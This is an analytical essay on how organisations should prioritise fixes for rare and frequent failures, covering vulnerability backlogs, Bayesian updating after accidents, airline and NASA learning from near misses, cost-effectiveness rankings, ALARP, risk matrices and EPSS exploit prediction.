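Frequent small problems also draw maintenance away from rare large ones. The engineer Marc Brooker illustrates this with an imaginary village of 100 houses. Each house has its own cornfield, woodpile and septic tank, but all share one well, because wells are expensive to drill and seldom break. Every week the maintenance team reviews what went wrong and divides its effort according to the number of problems. The well is one of 301 components and gets about 0.33% of the maintenance. When it breaks, all 100 houses lose their water, and everybody asks why the team hardly touched it all year.

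The team used data, but it counted problems instead of the harm they caused. A broken woodpile affects one house, while a broken well affects 100. If every component fails equally often, the well causes 25% of the harm. If the well fails only a tenth as often as the others, it causes about 3% of the harm but only about 0.03% of the problems, so a team that sets priorities by counting problems would give it about a hundredth of the attention its share of the harm warrants.

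Brooker doubts that better arithmetic is enough, because people give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily, and the team talks about woodpiles every week. He thinks people responsible for a system also need to talk regularly about the parts that rarely fail. This seems right, but the habit is hard to keep up because a weekly meeting about a well that has worked for ten years soon looks like the easiest one to cancel.

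A maintenance team that counts incidents may neglect the rare disaster until it happens. Public attention can have the opposite bias. Accidents at level crossings are frequent but usually make only local news, while a collision that killed 25 people led Congress to pass a law in about a month. A legislature that responds to disasters may therefore neglect the frequent accidents that do more harm in total.

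### More software flaws than anyone can patch

Software security has unusually good records of flaws waiting to be fixed, because companies and researchers publish those they find under standard reference numbers. NIST, the American standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts add each flaw's severity and the products it affects. Security teams use these details to decide what to patch.

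NIST aimed to analyse every published flaw. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still had a backlog of more than 30,000. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a computer scientist at the agency, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

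In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw in its database. Its analysts now concentrate on the flaws they consider most dangerous, including those in software that the federal government uses, and mark the others "not scheduled". That label is more accurate than those most organisations use, because when work arrives faster than people can do it, the queue keeps growing and nobody ever gets to the items at the bottom. The news site Forkast (2026) counted 45,207 new entries in the database between January and July 2026. At its record pace of 2025, NIST could have analysed only about half of them.

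Analysing a flaw is also much less work than patching it everywhere. A company doesn't need to patch every flaw, and Forkast argues that the number of known flaws bears little relation to the number attackers use. But the company has to guess which ones those will be. Suppose it has 1,000 unpatched flaws, of which attackers will eventually use 50, and its engineers can patch 100 a month. If they choose at random, they will patch about five of the 50 in the first month. Scoring systems are meant to help them choose better.

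AI made the queue much longer in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them had high or critical severity, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic and independent security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 (about 91%).

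The published totals rose too. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts the serious flaws reported by 21 large software makers and open-source projects. In June these organisations reported about 1,550, more than three times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement. The counts are rough because the organisations differ in what they report. Linux, for example, began giving numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024. But a change in one organisation's reporting would not easily triple the total for all 21, and the rise fits the timing of the new tools.

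Fortune (2026) reported that AI was finding flaws far faster than companies could patch them. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told the magazine that the problem was especially bad for organisations that run industrial equipment. A factory may have to stop production to update the computers that control its machines, and finding flaws faster doesn't make that cheaper.

Even so, this is a clear exception to the pattern of the trains and the reactor. Software companies started repairing large numbers of flaws because of a forecast about what attackers would soon be able to do, without waiting for a disaster. It probably helped that the forecast came with specific flaws in their own products, which the companies could check for themselves, and that one patch costs far less than 6,000 radio towers. But everyone who runs the software still has to install the patch, and in the meantime attackers can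 study it to work out what the flaw was.

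## How much one failure says about the next

Organisations often base their priorities on the last failure, as Congress did when it ordered automatic brakes for trains after the Chatsworth collision. Whether this is wise depends on how much they can learn about the next failure from the last one.

### The case against reacting

Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who analysed the Canva outage, argues in a Surfing Complexity post about overreaction that a recent incident, however severe, doesn't make anyone better at predicting the future. He complains that people who normally praise decisions based on data will extrapolate from a single outage. Meanwhile they neglect their other risks, and their fix may make one of those worse.

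One of his examples is the Yellowstone fires of 1988. The US Park Service let several fires started by lightning burn, and they grew to cover more than a million acres. The public was furious. A review team still thought that fire had a natural role in the parks, but the government suspended all such programmes until officials had written new plans. Putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up for a bigger one, so this precaution can increase the danger. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the review kept the policy and the suspension was meant to be temporary.

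The other example is the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the population against swine flu. Manufacturers produced the wrong strain, and people fought over who would be liable for injuries. Then doctors began diagnosing more cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the campaign. The pandemic never came, and the New York Times called the campaign a fiasco. If the pandemic had come, stopping the vaccinations would have led to more deaths. Hochstein can imagine officials being slower to start vaccinating the next time because they remember this campaign.

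Cook is right that an identical accident is already very unlikely, but the next accident can still share a flaw with the last one. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, reports that after faulty wiring caused a Delta rocket to fail in 1986, special teams in the American launch industry inspected the wiring of other boosters, engineers ran new tests, and technicians got new tools to avoid damaging wires before a launch. Twelve years later, another rocket failed because of the same type of simple problem.

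Still, a shared flaw isn't enough to justify fixing the last accident's flaws first. In the model with 30 equally dangerous flaws, fixing the three behind the last accident would prevent about 28% of later accidents, but so would fixing any other three. The last accident is a useful guide only if some flaws are more dangerous than others and people don't already know which.

### How far one failure should move an estimate

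Suppose a hazard causes failures at random, at some average yearly rate that nobody knows exactly. Statisticians often describe what people believe about such a rate with a gamma distribution, which depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Roughly, people know as much as if they had already watched the hazard for *b* years and seen *a* failures. Their expected yearly rate is *a*/*b*. If they then watch for *t* more years and see *n* failures, they add the new counts to the old ones, and the expected rate becomes

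(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*).

Take two hazards that people expect to cause one failure a century, a rate of 0.01 a year. For the first they have very little to go on, so *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 50. For the second they have the equivalent of 5,000 years of records, perhaps from hundreds of similar machines, with 50 failures in them. Ten years go by:

| Hazard | Expected yearly rate at the start | After ten years with no failure | After ten years with one failure |
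|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly known (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 50) | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| Well known (*a* = 50, *b* = 5,000) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 |

One failure raises the estimated rate of the poorly known hazard to two and a half times what it was, but hardly changes the estimate for the well-known hazard. Both hazards had the same expected rate before the failure, but the first was much less certain. On these figures, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one failure in about 25,000 years to one in 26 years, while the second's was plausibly between about one in 130 years and one in 80.

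This changes which fixes are worth paying for. Suppose a failure of either kind does $10 million of harm, and a fix that would prevent it costs $150,000 a year. Before any failure, neither fix is worth buying, because the expected loss is $100,000 a year in both cases. After one failure, the expected loss from the poorly known hazard rises to $250,000 a year, so that fix becomes worth buying. The expected loss from the well-known hazard rises only to about $102,000 a year, so its fix still isn't worth buying, however much publicity the accident received.

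So the critics are right about well-measured hazards but wrong about poorly understood ones. The hazard behind the Chatsworth collision was well measured, because the NTSB had been investigating such accidents for almost forty years, and one more could hardly change the estimated rate. The hazard at Chernobyl was poorly understood. Few people had believed that the dangerous conditions could occur, so the Soviet authorities were right to change their minds quickly.

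The winter of the 1976 swine flu campaign passed without a pandemic, but one such winter is almost no evidence about how often pandemics occur. An official who became less worried about them because of 1976 would be making the mistake that Hochstein describes. People knew much less about the vaccine's side effects, so a rise in a rare nerve disease was useful evidence about its safety, and it was reasonable to stop vaccinating and investigate.

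The formula assumes that the true rate stays the same, while Cook thinks the flaws are always changing. If he is right, old records are less informative than they seem, so *a* and *b* should be smaller and the latest failure should count for more. That is an odd result for someone who doubts the value of reacting to the latest failure. Cook also holds that running a system safely takes experience with failure, because operators need to know where its performance starts to break down. This is compatible with his doubts if people mostly learn a better general sense of the hazards, and only rarely how to stop that exact accident.

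People also have to choose *a* and *b*, and after a failure it is easy to cheat by picking values that support the conclusion they want. Someone who wants money for a fix can say the hazard was always poorly understood, and someone who doesn't can say the failure was a once-a-century event. Writing the numbers down in advance would help.

### Do organisations learn from failures?

If failures are informative, organisations should do better after them. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested this on rocket launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) and concluded that organisations learn more effectively from failures than from successes.

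Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used a regression to predict whether a launch would fail from the organisation's earlier record. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. These organisations also seemed to retain 89% of what they learned from a failure a year later, compared with 34% of what they learned from a success.

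Rockets are a good subject because failures are common and hard to hide. But Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a flaw in the usual method for this research, and they list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. The method predicts an outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing whatever had happened before. No learning was possible in these data, yet the method indicated that earlier failures made later ones significantly less likely. They repeated this with 1,000 simulated data sets, and in less than 1% of them did the method correctly find no effect.

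The reason is clearest if we group the attempts by how many failures came before them. Nearly every group is then a run of successes that ends with a failure, because that failure starts the next group. Within a group, the failure comes when the total of past successes is at its highest, so successes appear to lead to failure in the regression. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the estimated effect of past failures has to be protective to offset this.

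This is uncomfortably close to what Madsen and Desai found. Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted them, since each of the original studies varied the method in ways that may have reduced the problem. But the 89% and the 34% come from the same sort of model, so it's best not to rely on them.

Bennett and Snyder then applied a safer method of analysis to 111,719 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. About 1.1% of the patients died within a day. A patient was about 0.7 percentage points *more* likely to die that quickly if the previous patient at the same hospital had. Deaths two to ten operations earlier mostly made no detectable difference. Hospitals going through a bad spell would produce this pattern. A lesson that took a hospital six months to put into practice would not show up in this test, so the result is evidence only against fast learning.

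The paper won its journal's 2026 best paper award. The judges thought that small studies based on interviews and observation had been more informative on this subject than the large statistical ones, according to Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026). The small studies mostly found that learning was rare. Bennett and Snyder quote the researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said perhaps 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations blamed someone for 70% to 90%. Edmondson says many failures go unreported as a result.

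### Airlines

The evidence from airlines is better, though also messy. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. They measured each airline's record over the previous three years, giving older events less weight, instead of using a running total that could only grow. Airlines with more past events later had lower event rates, after allowing for factors such as size, age and profits. But each additional past event was associated with only 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. Also, an airline that has had an unusually bad three years will usually do better afterwards even if it learns nothing.

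The mix of causes within each of an airline's past accidents mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and found that airlines whose past events each had a more varied mix of causes had fewer events later. A typical difference in variety (one standard deviation) went with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, roughly a fifth of the average. The benefit was mainly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft.

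One executive described two accidents at the same airline within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics had forgotten to put covers back on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline decided that its emphasis on leaving on time had contributed to these seemingly unrelated accidents by encouraging both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry. It might not have noticed this after only one accident.

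Haunschild and Sullivan also found that having more events with a given type of cause did not reduce an airline's later events with that type of cause, except when the accidents had only one cause each. This gives Cook some support. Airlines apparently learned to prevent simple accidents from recurring, but after complicated ones, any safety improvement was general and did not eliminate the causes that investigators had named.

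The strongest evidence that people learn from accidents is how much safer flying has become. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for eleven large US airlines in 1957–60 and 1981–86, and the rate fell at all eleven. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8, and Delta from 10.9 to 1.6. In 2011, the safest year on record up to then, one passenger died for every 7.1 million who flew on the world's airlines.

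Many things besides accident investigations changed in those decades, including engines, navigation, weather forecasting and pilot training, and some would have improved anyway. Their effects are hard to separate from those of investigations, partly because lessons from crashes also reach airlines through new aircraft designs and rules. Comparing airlines is therefore a poor way to measure learning. If every airline adopts a fix after one of them crashes, the whole industry gets safer and the airline that crashed gains no advantage. So Haunschild and Sullivan's tiny effect is compatible with a lot of learning, but the long fall can't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

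### Near misses

An industry that learns well from accidents will gradually have fewer of them to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022), a non-profit organisation, makes this point about accidents and serious incidents at airlines. Near misses are the obvious replacement, because they are more common and nobody dies in them. But a near miss is harder to interpret, because it is bad news that the danger arose and good news that it did no harm.

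The same kind of counting can show which matters more. Split the accident rate into the rate at which a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it ends in harm. For the first, use the two hazards in the table above. For the second, suppose people know only as much as if they had seen two such situations, one of which ended in harm, so they put the chance at a half. After a near miss it is one in three, and after an accident it is two in three. The expected accident rates, if one dangerous situation arises in ten years, are:

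| How well people know how often the danger arises | At the start | After a near miss | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| Well | 0.0050 | 0.0034 | 0.0068 |

A near miss should worry people who had little idea that the danger could arise, but it is mildly reassuring to people who already knew how often it arises, because it is evidence that the system can keep the danger from causing an accident.

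Experiments suggest that people tend to find near misses, where luck helped prevent a failure, reassuring, including when they shouldn't. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students ran a simulated Mars rover, deciding what it should do each day using estimates of the damage to its wheels. Everyone got the same data on failures, but one group also got a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley argued that people treat a near miss as a success, and so feel safer and take more risk.

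Later experiments used floods and hurricanes. People who had read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, as were people with a special interest in risk and disasters who had read about them. In a hurricane experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate given a stated probability of damage, and near misses still strongly affected their decisions. This is a mistake, because someone who already knows the probability learns nothing about it from an earlier near miss.

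The effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes two kinds, which Dillon-Merrill explains in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*. People tend to prepare less for the next disaster if they see the near miss as a disaster they avoided, and more if they see it as one that almost happened, perhaps because some harm was done nearby.

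It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Dillon-Merrill cites a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions. Buying imaginary insurance costs nothing, so people in an experiment may be more easily swayed than people facing a real storm.

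There is some evidence, though, that companies react in a similar way. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. Chance could explain some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents, but it less easily explains why only the obviously dangerous near misses were followed by improvement. But some of the other near misses may have been harmless, with nothing to learn from them. Madsen told The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines still pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

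Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 shows how a risky habit can look safe. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane went through a 14-foot metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that this kind of approach had worked before, and that investigators thought a longer runway would probably have saved the plane that day too. Every earlier landing that used up most of a runway could have been a warning, but each ended safely, so nobody had a reason to investigate.

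NASA had a similar chance with the space shuttle in 2002, when *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, but it investigated only briefly. The following year, foam struck *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. According to strategy+business, investigators then interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. As with any ignored warning, whether NASA was careless in 2002 depends partly on how many other oddities it had seen on safe flights.

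Even careful counts can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports, looking for aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. Memphis had 5 cases in about 16,400 encounters between aircraft, and Atlanta had 21 in about 253,000. Memphis's rate was nearly four times as high, but it is based on only five cases. No aircraft collided at either airport, so nobody could tell whether the controllers at Memphis were running a greater risk or were just good at managing aircraft close together.

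Near misses can be counted only if someone reports them. Madsen also studied two decades of unmanned NASA missions and found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). At such times *n* falls because people report fewer near misses, so the estimated rate falls even though the real one may be rising.

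## Ways to choose fixes before the next failure

An organisation that learns well from its accidents and near misses still has to decide which fixes to pay for next. The basic method is to estimate how much expected loss each possible fix would remove, divide that by the fix's cost, and pay for the fixes with the highest ratios first until the money runs out.

Suppose a company has $100,000 to spend and five possible fixes. Costs are one-off, losses are yearly, and both are in thousands of dollars.

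| Fix | Cost | Expected loss removed per year | Removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 0.15 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| D | 25 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |

Fix A would prevent a repeat of the company's last accident, so nearly everyone wants it. Fix C deals with a failure that has never happened. The company's engineers put the chance of that failure at 0.5% a year and the loss at 20,000, an expected loss of 100 a year. They think C would cut that expected loss by 20%.

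The company buys the best-value fixes first, C and then B. It has 40 left, which isn't enough for A, so it buys E. These three fixes cost exactly 100 and remove 28 a year, more than any other set it can afford. If the managers insist on starting with A, which is a good fix in itself, they can't afford C. The best they can do is add B and D, which brings the total removed to 14.5 a year, about half as much.

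But nobody has measured the 0.5%. If C's failure is only a tenth as likely, C removes only 2 a year, and B, C and E together remove 10. The best set is then A, B and D, which the managers who wanted to respond to the last accident preferred.

The engineers don't need to know the exact probability, though. They only have to judge whether the chance of C's failure is above or below about 0.16% a year, or once in roughly 600 years, because the best set of fixes changes at that point. The company's own records won't help much, because 20 years without such a failure would be likely either way. The chance is about 90% if the yearly probability is 0.5% and about 97% if it is 0.16%.

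Ranking by value can also go slightly wrong because the company can't buy part of a fix. If the budget were 60 and C were unavailable, the company would buy B and E and remove 8 a year, when A alone would remove 9. Someone can check all 32 combinations of five fixes by hand, and a computer can check longer lists, but errors in the estimates will usually matter far more than this flaw in the ranking.

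### Cost per year of life

Health and safety economists have used this method for decades, measuring losses in years of life instead of money. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) is the best-known collection of such estimates, covering 587 American measures from vaccinations to pollution controls. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for control of toxic substances.

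In a report for the American think tank NCPA, Tammy Tengs later used some of these figures to compare four rules for setting priorities. She took ten measures on which the country was spending about $210 million a year and calculated how many years of life the same money would save under each rule.

| Rule for spending $210 million | Years of life saved per year |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
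| Measures that save the most years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

Nearly all the difference between the best rule and the worst comes from one small programme. Screening every black newborn for sickle cell disease would cost about $227,000 a year and save 961 years of life. If the measures that save the most years are funded first, heart transplants come before the screening and use up all the money. Choosing fixes by their total benefit can therefore leave no money for a small one that is much better value.

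All four rules in the table also did better than actual spending. Much of that gain came from getting doctors to advise every pregnant smoker to quit. This advice saves more money than it costs, but only about 80% of pregnant smokers were receiving it. So whether an organisation follows a sensible rule may matter more than which one it follows.

Tengs went on to calculate that 185 American measures were saving about 592,000 years of life a year for $21.4 billion, and that the same money could save 1,230,000. The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling attacked this calculation in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). According to her, 90 of the 185 were environmental measures, and the government had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs and her colleague John Graham had assumed that at least 59 of the others were at least partly in place,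 so they were reallocating money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that firms might have been taking some of these measures voluntarily, but it's hard to see why a firm would choose such expensive controls.

Dropping a poor fix frees money for a better one only if someone would otherwise have paid for the poor one. Managers in any organisation can easily overlook this.

Heinzerling also found some measures listed more than once, with very different figures. One estimate for banning a type of foam insulation was $11,000 per year of life, and another was $220,000. The two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million. In the company's example, an error of a bit over threefold in one probability changed the best choice, and these estimates differ about twentyfold. Such figures are too imprecise to reliably rank two measures whose estimates are within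 twenty times of each other, but they can still separate sickle cell screening, at $236 per year of life, from a radiation control at phosphorus plants that costs $5.4 million.

Heinzerling also objects that counting only years of life ignores illnesses that don't kill and damage to nature. Tengs and Graham also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a life saved in thirty years counts for less than a quarter as much as one saved today. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest, but Heinzerling argues that it doesn't for lives. Discounting also lowers the value of fixes for rare failures, whose benefits may be decades away.

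### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

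The British rule is stricter than the American negligence standard. For the Duluth drawbridge, an operator would have cost a quarter more than the expected loss if the chance of a flood was 8%. The city could reasonably have refused to hire one under the American standard, but probably not under the British rule, since a quarter more is hardly a gross disproportion.

HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) tells inspectors that the disproportion must always be gross, but HSE's guidelines don't define "gross". HSE notes that the courts haven't given much guidance either. Two careful inspectors could therefore disagree about the same measure.

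The British rule also doesn't help the company decide which fixes to make first. Over ten years, every fix in the example removes at least as much expected loss as it costs, so the rule would require all five, at a total cost of 185, even though the budget is only 100. This is still useful for the company to know, because somebody chose that budget. Fix A would pay for itself in less than seven years, so leaving it out to stay within budget is a bad bargain, even if B, C and E are the best use of the first 100.

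### Risk matrices

Instead of numbers, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. People place each danger in a box whose colour, often green, yellow or red, shows how urgent the danger is. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), matrices are popular because they are simple, look intuitive, and seem to work with little or no data.

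*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of dangers, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

On a risk matrix, dangers with the same expected loss lie on a curve, because a rarer failure must do more harm to have the same expected loss as a more common one. The matrix's boxes are rectangles, so these curves cut through them. As a result, a danger near the top corner of a green box can have a larger expected loss than one near the bottom corner of a yellow box.

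A matrix with four boxes is enough to show this. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with severity measured as a share of the worst possible loss, and both scales are split at 0.5. A danger in the lower half of both is "low", one in the upper half of both is "high", and the other two boxes are "medium".

| Danger | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
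| X | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Z | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

X is the largest of the three but gets the lowest rating. The probability and severity of each danger add up to 0.75. Among all dangers with that sum, every one in a "medium" box is smaller than every one in the "low" box, so someone who followed the matrix would get every comparison between the two boxes wrong and would do better by tossing a coin.

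This happens when probability goes down as severity goes up. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such dangers, and the blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through the proof, calls the result counter-intuitive. It should worry safety managers, because the dangers they deal with often follow this pattern. Frequent failures are mostly small, partly because people get rid of anything that is both frequent and disastrous.

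Many organisations also turn the boxes into scores, rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The ratings are only ranks, so a 4 needn't mean twice as much as a 2. If each step on either scale stands for a fivefold increase, a failure with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has five times the expected loss of one with likelihood 2 and severity 3, but it scores 5 and the other scores 6. Multiplying ranks this way makes rare disasters look less important than they are.

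The method also hides the number the company most needs, the chance of C's failure. If "unlikely" means less than 1% a year, that failure goes in the same box whether its chance is 0.5% or 0.05%, though the best use of the money is completely different in the two cases. A matrix rates only dangers, so it leaves out what a fix costs and how well it works.

Matrices usually separate dangers that differ enormously, and filling one in gets people from different departments to talk about what could go wrong. But JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a magazine for petroleum engineers, reviews 30 papers that recommended matrices as best practice and lists several known flaws of matrices, including that people tend to avoid the extreme boxes. A lack of data is also a poor reason to use a matrix instead of a calculation, because someone who can put a failure in the box for 0.1% to 1% has already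 given a numerical range, and could put both ends of it into the calculation to see whether the choice changes.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Software security offers the best chance of measuring the probabilities, because hundreds of thousands of flaws have been published, attackers use some of them every day, and security companies can observe the attacks. In a NIST paper, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) cite research finding that attackers have used only about 5% of published flaws, while companies repair about 16% of theirs each month. If those repairs always included the flaws attackers use, the backlog of unpatched flaws would matter much less.

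The older way to choose fixes is by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each software flaw from 0 to 10 based on how much damage it could do and how easy it is to attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will use the flaw in an attack within the next 30 days. This machine-learning model updates its estimates daily using facts such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, and whether anyone has published code for attacking it. Its developers train it on records of real attacks detected by several security companies' sensors.

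*Introducing EPSS v4*, published by the system's developer, Empirical Security, reports that choosing repairs by EPSS takes far fewer repairs than choosing them by severity. A company that repaired every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would repair about half of all published flaws and cover 74.6% of those that attackers used in the next month. Only about 6% of its repairs would be on flaws that attackers used. With EPSS, it could cover about the same share of used flaws by repairing 6% of published flaws, and 47% of its repairs would be on flaws that attackers used.

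The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks flaws that attackers exploit above other flaws. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

These figures cover all published flaws, including old ones that attackers have used for years. It is harder to predict which new flaws attackers will start using. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after each flaw was published, using the fourth version of EPSS. They assumed that a security team could look at only 5% of the flaws, and checked which flaws were added to the American government's catalogue of known exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

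| Flaws published | Joined the catalogue later | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS | In neither | Expected from choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 | about 0.6 |

In 2025, choosing flaws by EPSS caught eight times as many as a random choice would have, and three times as many as choosing by severity. The 2026 figures cover only eleven cases, too few to show whether the apparent reversal is real. Severity's result that year was also partly luck. So many flaws have a severity of exactly 9.8 that Martinuz and Ceravolo had to break ties, and they filled most of the list with the earliest published. Breaking the ties differently would have given severity anywhere from one to five of the eleven.

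Even with EPSS, the better list, a team in 2025 would have looked at 1,919 flaws to catch 16 that mattered, about 120 for each one. The two lists together still missed more than half of the flaws that mattered.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are harsher about EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They found that fewer than 20% of the flaws that joined the catalogue had ever scored above 50% beforehand, and concluded that EPSS fails to predict attacks with high confidence. This is true but a little unfair, because a team with a fixed budget needs the dangerous flaws near the top of its list, whatever their scores. Only about one new flaw in a thousand joined the catalogue in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, so a flaw with a 4% chance is already far more dangerous than most.

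A more serious problem is that EPSS doesn't factor in past attacks, so its estimates are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. Mell and Spring therefore advise security teams not to use EPSS alone, and suggest setting the probability to 100% for any flaw in a catalogue of known attacks. EPSS also predicts only whether attackers will use a flaw, so a company has to work out for itself how much harm an attack would do.

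Prediction came too late for many flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out 92 of the flaws published in the 2025 period because they were already in the catalogue by the thirtieth day, more than twice as many as joined over the following six months. For those 92, noticing the attacks and patching quickly would have helped a team more than a good forecast.

EPSS is about as good as forecasting gets, with daily feedback and thousands of cases to learn from. Nobody has anything like it for reactors or ferries, so an estimate such as the 0.5% for C's failure deserves much less trust than an EPSS score.

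### Fixes that overlap

Adding up the benefits of B, C and E assumes that they address separate failures. Suppose instead that B and E both act on the same accident path, which has an expected loss of 6 a year. B alone would halve that loss, removing 3, and E alone would cut it by five sixths, removing 5. Together they would leave half of one sixth of 6, or 0.5, so they would remove 5.5 rather than 8. B, C and E would then remove 25.5 at a cost of 100, while B, C and D would remove the same amount for 85.

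Fixes are most likely to overlap straight after an accident, when attention is on one path. If investigators recommend four fixes for that path, each with an independent 80% chance of blocking it, the first removes 80% of the risk of a repeat, the second another 16%, the third about 3% and the fourth less than 1%. The second can be worth having as a backup, but the third and fourth are worth paying for only if they also block other paths.

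Investigators can also miss a fix's effect on failures other than the one they are investigating. Suppose the failure behind the last accident has an expected loss of 10 a year, and fix A would remove 9 of that. For the same price, the company could buy fix F, which would halve the expected loss from that failure and from two others, whose expected losses are 8 and 6 a year. F would save 12 a year and A would save 9. A reviewer who looked only at the last accident would credit F with 5 and recommend A.

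A team should reassess the remaining fixes after each choice, because each fix it adopts changes the value of the others. For each fix, the team should also ask which other failures that fix would have made less likely. This doesn't require precise probabilities, and the team can often answer it from old incident reports. A fix that Bowditch and colleagues would grade as strong may be worth less than a weaker one if the strong fix blocks one rare path to failure and the weaker one makes ten paths less likely.

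The multiplication is valid only if the fixes fail independently. Two backup generators in the same basement will both stop in a flood, so the second adds much less protection than calculated.

### Pre-mortems

Every method so far starts from a list of failures, and the failure that matters may not be on it. In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, the psychologist Gary Klein described one way to lengthen the list, called a pre-mortem. A team that is about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. This makes doubts easier to raise, because the leader has asked for them and nobody has to oppose the plan.

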